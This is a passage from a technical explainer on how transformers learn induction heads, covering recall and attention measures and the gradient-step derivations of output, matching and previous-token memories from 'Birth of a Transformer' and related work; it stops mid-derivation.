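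Failures can also cluster at certain positions. Wang and Sato trained a model on sequences of 256 tokens and found that its previous-token memory had failed to store most of the pairs beyond position 128. A matrix with failures spread evenly over all positions could have the same overall score but behave differently. Wang and Sato's model is likely to fail every time on a trigger that first appears late in the sequence. Bietti and colleagues partly addressed this problem by also computing the score over shorter ranges of positions.

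Recall scores are also limited because someone has to guess the list of pairs in advance. Wang and Sato also trained a model that encodes the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions. Its first layer can look one step back by pairing each token with the distance −1. The original list of neighbouring positions would have been meaningless for this model, however well its first layer worked, so they had to replace it with a list of tokens. The matrix stored over 90% of the pairs on the new list.

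The list of pairs used to compute the recall score may be correct but incomplete. According to Bietti and colleagues' derivation, the first gradient step on the output memory also links the first layer's copy of each character to that character's unembedding. These extra pairs can affect predictions, but the score doesn't measure them. The score is also harder to apply when several heads share a role, because no single matrix then has to contain the whole list. Late in joint training, the scores for $W_O^2$ and $W_F$ get slightly worse, possibly because the model has reached a better solution than the one the list describes.

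Scores from different versions of the task aren't always comparable. With fixed triggers, Bietti and colleagues scored the matching memory only on those triggers, which they note is an easier test. With five triggers, the score changes in steps of 20 percentage points, and with one it can only be 0 or 100%.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Has this matrix stored these pairs yet? | Recall score |
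| Where does this head attend in a given text? | Attention weights |
| Do the predictions depend on this head? | Loss after disabling the head |
| How strong is each possible mechanism? | Coefficients of the weights |

Attention weights show what a head does when the model runs. The usual measure for a first-layer head is its average weight on the preceding token. For an induction head, it is the prefix-matching score, which Olsson and colleagues define as the average weight on the token to be copied when the model reads a repeated random sequence. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) computes this score at successive checkpoints of models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 1,000 sequences that each contain 50 random tokens twice.

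Such measures need no list of stored vectors, so they work on any transformer. They also reflect margins, because the softmax has already turned the scores into weights. A right partner with a margin of 0.1 adds 0.0043 to the average, whereas it would count as 1 in the recall score.

The chance levels of the previous-token and prefix-matching scores depend on the length of the text. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, calculated them for a head that spreads its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. The expected previous-token score is about 0.34 for 8 tokens and 0.024 for 256. For a random sequence of $K$ tokens repeated once, the expected prefix-matching score is about $\ln 2 / K$, or 0.014 for 50 tokens. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) corrects for length by dividing the attention on the right tokens by its value under uniform attention.

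Attention measures may give less advance notice of a drop in loss than recall scores do. Gonon and colleagues trained transformers to find the earlier vector correlated with the last one and to predict a transformed version of the vector after it. The previous-token and induction scores stayed near chance while the loss was flat, and rose just as the loss fell. If the output memory had stored its associations earlier, no attention measure could have detected it, since that matrix doesn't affect where its head attends.

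For the same reason, attention to the right token doesn't prove that a head copies it. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) scored all 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct language model on matching and copying separately, and only seven passed both tests. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) likewise found that, in the Pythia language models, a probe for matching alone did worse than one that also included copying.

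Testing whether the predictions depend on a head requires an intervention. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* disables the three heads that attend most to the preceding token and compares the resulting increase in loss on copyable tokens with the increase after disabling other heads.

Muşat and colleagues instead described all the weights with a few coefficients. They proved that training a simplified two-layer model changes only 19 independent coefficients, however many weights the model has. One of them is the strength with which each label attends to the item before it. Only three grow large, and together they form an induction head. Tracking the coefficients shows how strong each mechanism is at every training step. It would also reveal a competing mechanism that nobody had thought to look for, because the 19 coefficients describe the whole network.

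The proof requires weights that start at zero, gradients averaged over the entire data distribution, and data whose statistics don't change when the item, label or position vectors are rotated. This symmetry forces all items to share the same coefficients, so common and rare items have equal strength. In text their strengths do differ, as the weak entries for capital letters suggest. Finding these differences requires checking the weights pair by pair.

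## The output memory: learning from uniform attention

Gradient descent can fill the output memory before either attention head has learned anything. An untrained head averages over all the positions it can see, so at first the second layer passes the output memory a blend of the whole text so far. The blend doesn't show which character followed the trigger, but when a trigger appears for the second time, its output token must already be in the text. The trigger is the only other character guaranteed to be there. Contexts in which "b" is the right answer therefore contain slightly more "b" than contexts in general, and the output memory can learn from that difference.

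In a single sequence, the surplus is too small to distinguish from chance. With 256 positions, 65 equally common characters, and a trigger that has occurred only once before, any given character occurs about 3.9 times by chance, give or take 2, and the output token occurs once more than that. But across 1,000 sequences with the answer "b", the average count of "b" is uncertain by only about 0.06, while the surplus is still 1. A gradient averages over many sequences, so it can reflect a regularity that would barely help with any single prediction.

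The surplus is usually larger in the data that Bietti and colleagues trained on, because triggers tend to recur there. If a trigger makes up 5% of the text, its output token gets an extra 5% of the positions, about 13 times what a single occurrence in 256 positions would add.

### The gradient compares average inputs

The first lemma in *Birth of a Transformer* covered a matrix whose input is a single token embedding. Lemma 2 extends it to any input vector $x$, including a blend of many embeddings. If the unembeddings are fixed and $y$ is the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

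$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} p(y=k)\; w_U(k)\,\big(\hat\mu_k - \mu_k\big)^\top$$

with

$$\mu_k = \mathbb{E}[x \mid y=k], \qquad \hat\mu_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\hat p(k \mid x)}{p(y=k)}\; x\right]$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average input when $k$ is the right answer, and $\hat\mu_k$ is an average of all inputs, weighted by the probability the model gives to $k$.

The proof is the same as for a single token, with $x$ in place of the token's embedding. Averaged over the data, the predicted probabilities contribute $p(y=k)\,\hat\mu_k$, and the right answers contribute $p(y=k)\,\mu_k$.

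For each $k$, a gradient descent step adds a link from $\mu_k$ to the unembedding of $k$ and subtracts a link from $\hat\mu_k$ to the same unembedding. The links stop changing when the two averages are equal.

At the start of training, the model gives every answer the probability $1/N$. If the answers really are equally common, $\hat\mu_k$ is just the overall average input $\bar\mu$, and a step of size $\eta$ from zero produces

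$$W = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} w_U(k)\,\big(\mu_k - \bar\mu\big)^\top$$

For each answer, the first step stores the difference between the average input that goes with that answer and the overall average input. Anything equally common in both averages cancels out.

### Learning to ignore position

Bietti and colleagues illustrate the lemma with a small classification problem. The input is $x = w_E(y) + p_t$, where $w_E(y)$ is the embedding of the right answer and $p_t$ is the embedding of a random position. A good classifier has to use $w_E(y)$ and ignore $p_t$.

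The position has nothing to do with the answer, so its average is the same for every $k$:

$$\mu_k = w_E(k) + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar w_E + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$$

where $T$ is the number of positions and $\bar w_E$ is the average token embedding. In the difference $\mu_k - \bar\mu$, the position terms disappear and leave $w_E(k) - \bar w_E$. After one step, the matrix scores the right answer at about $\eta/N$ and each wrong one at about $-\eta/N^2$, exactly as if the inputs had never contained positions. A new input still includes $p_t$, but the matrix has stored no link for it, so it adds only the small noise of imperfect orthogonality.

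The cancellation is exact because the lemma uses true averages, which would require infinite data. With ten examples of each answer, $\mu_k$ would include the ten positions where those examples occurred, each at a tenth of the token's strength. The matrix would then slightly favour $k$ whenever one of those positions came up again. Bietti and colleagues call their single step highly idealized and leave the theory for limited data and dimensions to later work.

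### One step on the output memory

The same calculation works for $W_O^2$, where the irrelevant part of the input is much larger. Bietti and colleagues derive this in a simplified setting with one trigger per sequence, equally likely characters, and no feed-forward matrix. The loss counts only the prediction at position $T$, where the trigger appears for the second time. The trained matrices start at zero, although random starting values should behave similarly in high dimensions.

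With both heads attending uniformly, the output memory's input is

$$x = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} W_V^2\,\big(w_E(z_t) + \varepsilon_t\big)$$

The vector $\varepsilon_t$ contains everything at position $t$ except the token's own embedding, which leaves the position embedding $p_t$ and the first layer's output, a remapped average of positions 1 to $t$.

Now compare sequences whose answer is $k$ with sequences in general. Let $t_o$ be the position where the output token first appears, just after the trigger's first occurrence. Knowing the answer reveals nothing about which character is the trigger, where it first appears or what the other characters are. It changes only the token at $t_o$, which is certain to be $k$ instead of being equally likely to be any of the $N$ characters. All the rest cancels, and the difference in the average input is

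$$\mu_k - \bar\mu = \frac{1}{T}\, W_V^2\big(w_E(k) - \bar w_E\big) + \frac{\tau}{T}\, W_V^2\big(w_1(k) - \bar w_1\big)$$

where $w_1(k)$ is again the first layer's copy of $k$, and $\bar w_1$ is the average copy. The first term is the output token itself, with its $1/T$ share of the second layer's attention. The second term exists because the output token also entered the first layer's averages, and $\tau$ measures how much of it got in that way.

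Putting this difference into the formula for the first step gives the strength of every pair. Let $s_{jk}$ be the score that the new matrix gives to the unembedding of $k$ when its input is the remapped embedding of $j$. Then

$$s_{jj} \approx \frac{\eta}{NT}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right), \qquad s_{jk} \approx -\frac{\eta}{N^2 T} \quad \text{for } k \neq j$$

For 65 characters and 256 positions, $NT$ is 16,640, so the correct pair's strength is about 1/16,640 of the step size. In the ideal case, the recall score would already be 100%, however small the strengths are.

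Wang and Sato repeated the derivation for a model with relative positions, in which the values contain no position information, and got the same strengths. This is expected, since absolute positions had already cancelled out of the average.

### An unwanted pair for every character

The second term in $\mu_k - \bar\mu$ makes the output memory store a link from the first layer's copy of each character to that character's unembedding. The hand-built circuit doesn't contain this link. The link's strength is $\tau\eta/(NT)$, so the size of $\tau$ matters.

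Under uniform attention, the first-layer head at position $t$ gives each visible token a weight of $1/t$. The output token is visible from $t_o$ onwards, so

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_o}^{T} \frac{1}{t}\right]$$

The sum is roughly $\ln(T/t_o)$. In a sequence of 256, it is 3.3 if the output token first appears at position 10, 0.70 if it first appears in the middle, and 0.03 if it first appears at position 250. If every position from 2 to 256 is equally likely, as the simplified task implies, the average is 0.98, so the unwanted link is about as strong as the wanted one.

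While attention is uniform, the extra link does little harm. Like the wanted link, it favours characters that appear in the context, with more weight on early ones. But it would be a serious problem in the finished circuit. In "c a b d a", the second-layer head should attend to position 3, which holds both "b" and $w_1(a)$. After only its first training step, the output memory would use "b" to raise the score for "b", and $w_1(a)$ to raise the score for "a" by nearly as much.

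Bietti and colleagues expect later training to remove these links once attention has moved to the right tokens, and Lemma 2 indicates how. With sharp attention, the model would give "a" too much probability whenever the input contained the first layer's copy of "a". This copy would then make up a large part of $\hat\mu_a$. It would make up very little of $\mu_a$, because a trigger rarely has itself as its output token, so the next training steps would subtract the link.

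### Why the predictions stay near chance

An output memory with the right pairs is still almost useless for prediction while attention is uniform, partly because its effect on the logits is tiny. A single occurrence of a character makes up $1/T$ of the blend, and the memory multiplies it by about $\eta/(NT)$. Even counting the extra link, the occurrence raises that character's logit by less than a millionth of the step size. Wang and Sato take every probability to be $1/N$ at this stage, even after a further step on the matching memory.

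More training would strengthen the pairs but wouldn't solve the problem, because the memory raises the score of every character in the blend, and the blend includes everything in the context. In the simplified task, the best strategy using only character counts is to guess the most frequent character, which is right less than 4% of the time, compared with 1.5% for a random guess. The trigger stands out slightly because it must appear twice, but knowing the trigger doesn't help, since the generator draws the output token independently of it.

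### How much data and how many dimensions it takes

To test the one-step account on limited data, Bietti and colleagues estimated the averages $\mu_k$ and $\mu$ from samples and computed

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big\{k = \arg\max_{k'} \big(W_V^2\, w_E(k')\big)^\top (\mu_k - \mu)\Big\}$$

This is the share of answers $k$ for which the difference in average inputs points most strongly towards the remapped embedding of $k$. It estimates, without training anything, how well the memory would do after a single step from zero. The samples came from the task with five random triggers and uniformly drawn output tokens, in batches of 8,192 characters (32 sequences of 256). The dimension ranged from 32 to 2,048.

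The averages already contained a usable signal after a handful of batches, or tens of thousands of characters. That isn't much data. Five batches contain 160 sequences with five triggers each, so the generator draws only 800 output tokens, about 12 for each of the 65 characters. Repeated triggers probably help a great deal, because if the right character appeared only one extra time in each of a dozen sequences, it would be hard to separate from the 64 others.

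Accuracy also rose with the dimension. Overlaps between random vectors add chance fluctuations in the counts of other characters to each score, and these overlaps shrink as the dimension grows. By a rough estimate, they multiply the sampling noise by $\sqrt{1 + 2N/d}$, which is 2.25 at $d = 32$, 1.42 at $d = 128$ and 1.03 at $d = 2{,}048$. More data reduces the sampling noise itself.

The test's input is an average of token embeddings, without positions or the first layer's output. The test checks whether limited samples are enough to find the wanted pairs, but it can't show how the unwanted pairs behave.

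In a second test, Bietti and colleagues trained only $W_O^2$ by gradient descent, in dimensions from 32 to 1,024. Higher dimensions again led to faster learning. With a learning rate tuned for each dimension, 128 dimensions were enough for the recall score to rise quickly within a few iterations. With the same learning rate for every dimension, the low-dimensional models fell further behind. The researchers think this happened because the best learning rate changes with dimension under the standard way of scaling a network's initial weights.

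Training this matrix alone is a convex problem because the logits are linear in $W_O^2$ and the loss is a convex function of the logits. Gradient descent therefore can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it can be slow. Bietti and colleagues hypothesize that more dimensions make the problem better conditioned, meaning that the loss curves more evenly in different directions, so one step size works well for all of them.

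Capacity may also matter at the low end. Barnfield and colleagues' thresholds, which are only a rough guide at this size, imply that a plain sum of outer products needs about 47 dimensions to recall 65 pairs, and that the best possible matrix needs about 23. A 32-dimensional model is between the two, so after one step it would probably still get some pairs wrong, which further training could correct.

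### Freezing some matrices for 300 iterations

The derivation shows that the output memory can learn first. To test whether it has to, Bietti and colleagues trained the simplified model with some of its matrices frozen for the first 300 of 1,000 iterations. They removed the feed-forward matrix and computed the loss only on output tokens from a trigger's second occurrence onwards, so the model only had to learn copying. All four runs used five random triggers, 128 dimensions and a learning rate of 0.2.

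| Frozen until iteration 300 | Free to learn | Result while frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Output memory | Both key-query matrices | Neither key-query matrix learns its pairs |
| Both key-query matrices | Output memory | The output memory learns its pairs, but accuracy stays poor |
| Matching memory | Output memory and previous-token memory | The previous-token memory is harder to learn |
| Previous-token memory | Output memory and matching memory | The matching memory is easier to learn |

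The first run is the strongest evidence that the output memory must be learned first. After 300 iterations of training alone, the key-query matrices had stored nothing useful. Attending to the right position lowers the loss only if the output memory can turn the token there into the right prediction. If $W_O^2$ were zero, the second head would contribute nothing wherever it attended, so the key-query matrices would have zero gradient. A random $W_O^2$ does produce some output, but it has no consistent relation to the right answer, so on average the key-query matrices have little to learn from it.

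In the second run, the output memory's recall score rose while both heads still averaged over the context, as the derivation predicts. Bietti and colleagues compare the model at this point to a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order. They note that Snell and colleagues made a similar observation in a different setup in the 2021 paper *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*. Once training included the key-query matrices, these matrices stored their own pairs and the model reached near-perfect accuracy.

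The last two runs compare the two attention layers. The matching memory learned more easily with the previous-token memory frozen than the previous-token memory did with the matching memory frozen, which suggests that the second layer is normally learned first. This dependence between the layers is weaker than the dependence on the output memory. Training both key-query matrices together seemed to work better than holding either back, possibly because progress in one improves the signal for the other. The previous-token memory learned its pairs for the first 64 positions much sooner than those for later positions, probably because a trigger's first occurrence tends to be early in the sequence.

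Freezing shows what each matrix can learn without the others, but not what happens when all three train from the start. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in that case, the parts of the circuit emerge in a fixed sequence in their simplified model. The relative speeds also depend on the learning rates. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) varied these rates separately and found that faster learning in the query and key parameters makes attention sharper. According to the same paper, a 2023 analysis by Tian and colleagues assumed that the output and value parameters learn faster. The first freezing run gives a reason for such an order, at least in the copying task. A higher learning rate for the key-query matrices wouldn't remove it, because a gradient close to zero stays close to zero when multiplied by that rate.

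On other tasks, the output side may not be learned first. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) used a task in which the target depends on several groups of earlier positions, each through its own matrix. Training again began from uniform attention, but the model learned each attention pattern together with its matrix, one pattern at a time. The order may differ because the output memory in the copying task needs the same associations wherever the answer is, so the model can learn them before it attends to the right position. If different positions need different matrices, a single average mixes them, and the model can't separate them until its attention distinguishes the positions.

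## The matching memory: learning which token to attend to

The freezing experiment showed that the key-query matrices learn nothing useful until the output memory has stored its pairs. Lemma 4 of *Birth of a Transformer* explains why with a formula for the matching memory's gradient when that matrix is still zero.

### Why the gradient depends on the output memory

Let $v_{t,k} = w_U(k)^\top W_O^2 W_V^2\, x_t$ be the amount that position $t$ would add to the logit of character $k$ if the head attended only to $t$. At the start, each of the $T$ positions gets a weight of $1/T$. Raising one position's score slightly takes weight from all the others, so the logit of $k$ rises if $v_{t,k}$ is above the average over positions and falls if it is below. Lemma 4 multiplies this effect by the prediction error. With the query on the left, the gradient is

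$$\nabla_{W_K^2} L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat p(k \mid X) - \mathbb{1}\{y=k\}\big)\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{t,k}\; x_T\,(x_t - \bar x)^\top\right]$$

Here $X$ is the sequence of inputs to the second layer, $y$ is the right answer, $x_T$ is the input at the current position, and $\bar x$ is the average input. A gradient step compares the keys at positions that would raise the logit of the right answer with the average key, and links the current query to whatever those keys contain more of.

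Every term contains $v_{t,k}$, which depends on $W_O^2$, so the matching memory can't learn anything useful while the output memory is empty or random. After the output memory's first step, $v_{t,k}$ is about $\alpha = \eta/(NT)$ if position $t$ holds $k$, and close to zero otherwise. The inner sum then picks out exactly the positions that hold the right answer.

Other models have the same dependence. In Muşat and colleagues' simplified transformer, which reads $n$ item-label pairs, the matching coefficient initially grows at a rate of $\gamma/(2n^2)$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the output coefficient. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a key-query step in a three-token model whose value matrix already stores the right pairs. The step creates a gap in attention scores proportional to the strength of those pairs. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies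 a model that looks up the value of a variable and uses it in modular addition. It assumes that the first attention layer and the addition step already work, and training then turns the second layer's key-query matrix into the associative memory that connects them.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, proved that training the output layer before attention matters for a simpler task, deciding whether a string contains a particular symbol that the model has to discover. They start from uniform attention and any output weights chosen without knowing the symbol. If the first step trains attention, then whatever the size of that step, even the best possible output layer leaves a substantial loss for some target symbol. Taking one output step before the attention step allows further output training to make the loss as small as desired for every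 symbol.

They also tested these orders on a version of Bietti and colleagues' copying task with 50 symbols. Their first layer already attends to the previous token, so only the matching and the output remain to be learned. The results are averages over 50 runs:

| Training order | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 2% | 3.90 |
| Output only | 16% | 2.70 |
| One attention step, then output | 26% | 2.58 |
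| One output step, then one attention step | 100% | 3.20 |
| One output step, one attention step, then output | 100% | 0.001 or less |

Training attention alone leaves the model at chance, which for 50 symbols is 2% accuracy and a loss of 3.91. One training step on the output followed by one on attention is enough for the model to rank the right symbol highest every time, but the loss stays high until further training strengthens the output.

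The rule is weaker in wider models. Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads on a task that required finding two symbols, and training only the attention reached 94% accuracy, about the same as the output-first plan. They suggest that with several heads, some are likely to start with random output weights that favour a target symbol, which gives their attention a useful gradient from the beginning. Bietti and colleagues' simplified model has only one head per layer, so it is less likely to start with such weights.

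### A faint trace of the previous token

Even with a working output memory, the gradient is useful only if something in the keys distinguishes the right position. In the finished circuit, the first layer copies the previous token into each position, but at this stage it is untrained and averages over all the tokens it can attend to. That average still contains some information about token order, because a head cannot attend to later tokens.

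Suppose the sequence has 256 positions. The trigger "a" first appears at position 127, its output "b" follows at position 128, and "a" appears again at position 256. With first-layer weights of $1/t$ at position $t$, the positions contain the following amounts of $w_1(a)$:

| Position | Token | Amount of $w_1(a)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 126 | Ordinary characters | 0 |
| 127 | "a" | 1/127, or 0.0079 |
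| 128 | "b" | 1/128, or 0.0078 |
| 200 | Ordinary character | 1/200, or 0.0050 |
| 256 | "a" | 2/256, or 0.0078 |
| Average over all positions | | 0.0028 |

The position of "b" therefore has 0.0050 more of $w_1(a)$ than the average position, which is about $1.3/T$. It beats the earlier positions because they come before the trigger, and most of the later ones because their averages include more tokens. For a trigger whose output first appears at $t_o$, the excess in Bietti and colleagues' derivation is

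$$\gamma_T = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1/t_o - m(t_o)\,\big], \qquad m(t_o) = \frac{1}{T}\Big(\frac{1}{T} + \sum_{s \ge t_o-1}^{T} 1/s\Big)$$

Here $m(t_o)$ is the average amount over all positions. The $1/T$ inside the brackets accounts for the second "a", which only the last position can attend to. The excess is positive no matter where the trigger first appears, but it is much larger when the trigger appears early. It is 0.087 if the output is at position 10 and 0.0039 at position 250. If all positions are equally likely, the average excess is 0.016, about three times the excess at the halfway point.

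The gradient turns this excess into a stored pair. The query at position 256 contains $w_E(a)$, and the keys at positions holding the right answer contain a surplus of $w_1(a)$. The step adds the outer product of the two, so that

$$w_E(a)^\top W_K^2\, w_1(a) \approx \frac{\alpha\eta}{TN}\,\gamma_T$$

The output token doesn't appear in this pair. "b" may follow "a" in one sequence and "m" may follow it in the next, but both sequences strengthen the link between "a" and the first layer's copy of "a". The gradient can therefore store a rule for finding the output token even though that token changes between sequences.

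The link is extremely weak at first, with a strength of about $\eta^2$ divided by 55 billion if both matrices use the same step size $\eta$. Bietti and colleagues point out that a large enough step makes the attention sharper. But however strong the link becomes, it alone can't make the head single out "b", because position 127 contains slightly more of $w_1(a)$ than the position of "b" does, and position 256 contains the same amount. The first layer also has to become more selective.

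Muşat and colleagues use the same trace to explain why their matching coefficient starts to grow slowly. The label right after an item has the largest share of that item in its average, but with $n$ pairs that share is only $1/(2n-1)$. The second layer's uniform attention contributes another factor of about $1/n$, so the growth rate falls as the inverse square of the context length. This case is cleaner than Bietti and colleagues' task because the item in question always belongs to the last pair and no position attends to itself, so the right label is the only position whose average contains any of the item.

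### The assumptions behind the three-step theorem

The derivation is the middle part of Theorem 3 in *Birth of a Transformer*. According to this theorem, one gradient step on each matrix, in the order output memory, matching memory, previous-token memory, produces the induction head. The paper states the theorem informally and proves it for a setting much simpler than the one in its experiments:

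| | Derivation | Freezing experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | One, which appears exactly twice | Five, which can appear many times |
| Character frequencies | All characters equally likely | Shakespeare statistics, except for the output tokens |
| Loss | Only at the second occurrence | At every occurrence from the second onwards |
| Training | One step per matrix from zero, with infinite data | Many steps from random values, in batches of 512 sequences |
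| Inputs to the second layer | Keys receive only the first layer's output, while queries and values receive only the original embeddings | Keys, queries and values all receive the full sum |
| Embeddings | Enough dimensions to ignore overlaps | 128 dimensions |

The derivation also treats every predicted probability as $1/N$ until the last step. For the previous-token memory, it also replaces the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation and restricts the first layer to attending by position and copying tokens.

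Some of these assumptions look harmless. For example, a loss on later occurrences is a weighted sum of losses like the one in the derivation. Separating the inputs to the second layer matters more, because it leaves out a stronger link than the one the derivation finds. If the keys also contained the original embeddings, the same step would link $w_E(a)$ to itself with a negative weight, because the trigger is almost never the right answer in this task. For 65 characters and the positions above, this link would be roughly eight times as strong as the one the derivation finds. It would probably help, because it would steer the head away from the two positions that hold "a".

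### Does the proof cover the experiment?

So far the calculation has followed only the first appearance of "b". But "b" can also appear elsewhere by chance, and each extra appearance adds its own keys to the gradient. Bietti and colleagues put an upper limit on the total effect and arrive at

$$\frac{TN}{\alpha\eta}\; w_E(j)^\top W_K^2\, w_1(i) \approx \text{signal}_{ij} + \text{error}_{ij}$$

The signal is at least of order $1/T$ for a correct pair, where $i = j$, and zero for all other pairs. The error can affect any pair and is at most of order $T/N$, roughly the number of times a given character appears by chance. The bound treats all these appearances as if they contributed error in the same direction.

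For the signal to be larger than the error bound, $N$ must be much larger than $T^2$. With 256 positions, the vocabulary must be much larger than 65,536, but the experiments used 65 characters. In the experiments, the signal is about 0.005, while $T/N$ is 3.9, nearly 800 times as large. With 65 characters, the condition would hold only for sequences much shorter than 8 characters. The condition requires that hardly any character repeats by chance, and in the experiments characters repeat constantly. The proof therefore doesn't cover the setting where Bietti and colleagues saw the matching memory form.

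Tightening that one term wouldn't be enough, because the derivation also leaves errors of order $1/N$. For 65 characters, $1/N$ is 0.015, which is three times the signal at the halfway point. According to the paper, the signal stands out when $N$ is large and $T$ is moderate.

Bietti and colleagues call the $T/N$ bound crude and remark that the error "may be controlled much more finely" because the ordinary characters have almost the same distribution whatever the right answer is. They don't carry out the finer calculation, and neither do Wang and Sato, who repeat the derivation for relative positions with the same $1/T$ signal and $T/N$ error.

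In the simplified task, we can calculate how much chance appearances of "b" change the signal, using the example with "b" at position 128 and assuming exactly orthogonal vectors. Across all 256 positions, the deviations from the average amount of $w_1(a)$ add up to zero. Positions 127, 128 and 256 each have about 0.005 more than the average, so the other 253 positions have a combined deficit of 0.015. Each of those positions holds a chance "b" with probability 1/64, so the chance appearances change the signal on average by $-0.015/64$, or about $-0.0002$, which reduces it from 0.0050 to 0.0048.

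The first layer's weights add up to 1 at every position, so a surplus of $w_1(a)$ comes with an equal deficit spread over the other 64 characters. Each wrong pair gets about $-0.00008$, compared with 0.0048 for the right one. With unlimited data, a single step would give a perfect recall score even at $N = 65$ and $T = 256$.

The published bound thus fails because of a weakness in the bound itself, and the mechanism works at the size of the experiment. But this calculation keeps all the other simplifications, so it doesn't cover five recurring triggers, uneven character frequencies, small batches or overlapping embeddings. For the actual training runs, the evidence is still the rise in recall scores.

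### When positions compete with tokens

The same gradient step also links positions to each other, because the query at the end of the sequence contains $p_T$ as well as $w_E(a)$, and the keys contain averages of position vectors. *Birth of a Transformer* calls the resulting terms spurious and doesn't analyse them further.

*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song, Bietti and colleagues, 2025) showed that such links can take over. It used a one-layer model whose input at each position already includes the previous token, so matching doesn't depend on a faint trace. In the training data, $\ell$ irrelevant tokens precede the trigger's first appearance, and another $\ell$ separate its output from the second trigger. This puts the answer at position $\ell+2$ and the second trigger at position $2\ell+3$. A model can find the answer by matching the trigger, or by learning which answer position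 goes with each position of the second trigger.

After one step on the value matrix and one on the key-query matrix, the model has stored both token links and position links. They are equally strong when there is a single trigger and a single value of $\ell$. Varying $\ell$ weakens the position links, because each length needs its own, while sequences of every length strengthen the same token link. Adding triggers instead weakens the token links, since each trigger needs a separate one. This probably also contributes to the slower learning with random triggers in Bietti and colleagues' experiments.

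Kawata and colleagues measure the balance with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\, q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

where $q_\ell$ is the share of training sequences with length $\ell$. If every sequence has $\ell = 3$, then $R = 1$. If $\ell$ is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 8, $R$ falls to 0.27. They proved that the model learns to match tokens if $R$ is below a threshold of order one over the number of triggers. Above a threshold of the same order, it fails on some sequences in which the two gaps differ, even though it can be perfectly accurate on data like its training set.

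The theorem has a version for limited data. For a fixed $\ell$ and number of triggers, it requires a number of sequences proportional to $N^3$ for the key-query step and $N^5$ for the value step, up to logarithmic factors. In practice, 8,192 sequences were enough to see the switch from positions to tokens as the lengths became more varied. A three-layer transformer with all its parameters trained together showed the same switch, though less sharply.

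In Bietti and colleagues' data, triggers recur at irregular distances, which should keep the position links weak. Wang and Sato's model has no absolute positions to link, but Kawata and colleagues do not establish which shortcuts a model with relative positions could learn instead.

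## The previous-token memory: learning to look one step back

After the first two gradient steps, the output memory can turn an attended token into a prediction, and the matching memory links "a" to the first layer's copy of "a". The first layer is still untrained, so every position from the first "a" onwards holds a trace of "a", and the second-layer head attends to all these positions.

In this state, the model tends to predict the trigger itself, which is nearly always wrong because a trigger is rarely its own output token. In the earlier example, with "a" at positions 127 and 256 and "b" at position 128, both "a"s score at least as high as "b". Even if the matching memory had a strength of 1,000, the two "a"s would together get about 8% of the attention and "b" about 4%. *Birth of a Transformer* describes this state but still treats every predicted probability as $1/N$, which is reasonable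 if the first two steps were small.

The model would do better if position 128 attended only to position 127. Position 128 would then hold a full copy of "a" instead of 1/128 of one. But if all the other positions also attended one step back, the two "a"s would hold copies of the tokens before them and no longer match.

### How the gradient reaches the first layer

The previous-token memory affects the prediction only by changing where the second layer attends. To calculate its gradient, Bietti and colleagues replace the second layer's softmax with a linear approximation:

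$$\bar\sigma(u)_t = \frac{1}{T}\Big(1 + u_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} u_s\Big)$$

In the approximation, each position starts with $1/T$ of the attention and gains or loses in proportion to how far its score $u_t$ is from the average. If one position among 256 scores 0.1 and the rest score 0, the approximation is off by about 0.5%. If that position scores 5 instead, the approximation gives it 2.3% of the attention, while the real softmax gives it 37%. The derivation therefore describes a matching memory that has stored the right pairs only weakly.

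Let $g_s = x_T^\top W_K^2\, w_1(z_s)$ measure how well the token at position $s$ matches the current token. As before, $v_{t,k}$ is the amount that position $t$ would add to the logit of $k$, and $\bar v_k$ is its average over positions. With the query on the left, Lemma 5 gives

$$\nabla_{W_K^1} L = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\hat p(k \mid X) - \mathbb{1}\{y=k\}\big)\, \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(v_{t,k} - \bar v_k\big)\, \frac{1}{t}\sum_{s \le t} g_s\; p_t\,(p_s - \bar p_{1:t})^\top\right]$$

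where $\bar p_{1:t}$ is the average of the first $t$ position vectors. A gradient step links position $t$ to position $s$ if $t$ holds the right answer and $s$ holds an earlier occurrence of the current token. In the example, these are the positions of "b" and the first "a".

The other two memories supply the factors $v_{t,k}$ and $g_s$. If either memory is empty, its factor is zero and so is the gradient. This explains why the previous-token memory comes last in the three-step theorem. It also fits the freezing experiment, where this memory was harder to learn while the matching memory was frozen at its random starting values. In some proofs for other models, including the one in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the first layer is trained first.

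The step stores links between positions, regardless of which tokens occupy them. Sequences with a trigger at position 126 strengthen the link from 127 to 126, whatever the trigger is, and that link applies to every other sequence. The experiments support this: when Bietti and colleagues drew output tokens from the Shakespeare statistics instead of uniformly, the output and matching memories learned their pairs less well, but the previous-token memory did about as well as before.

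### Why later positions get weaker links

Let $t_q$ be the position where the trigger first appears. After one step from zero, the strength of the link from position $t$ to the one before it is

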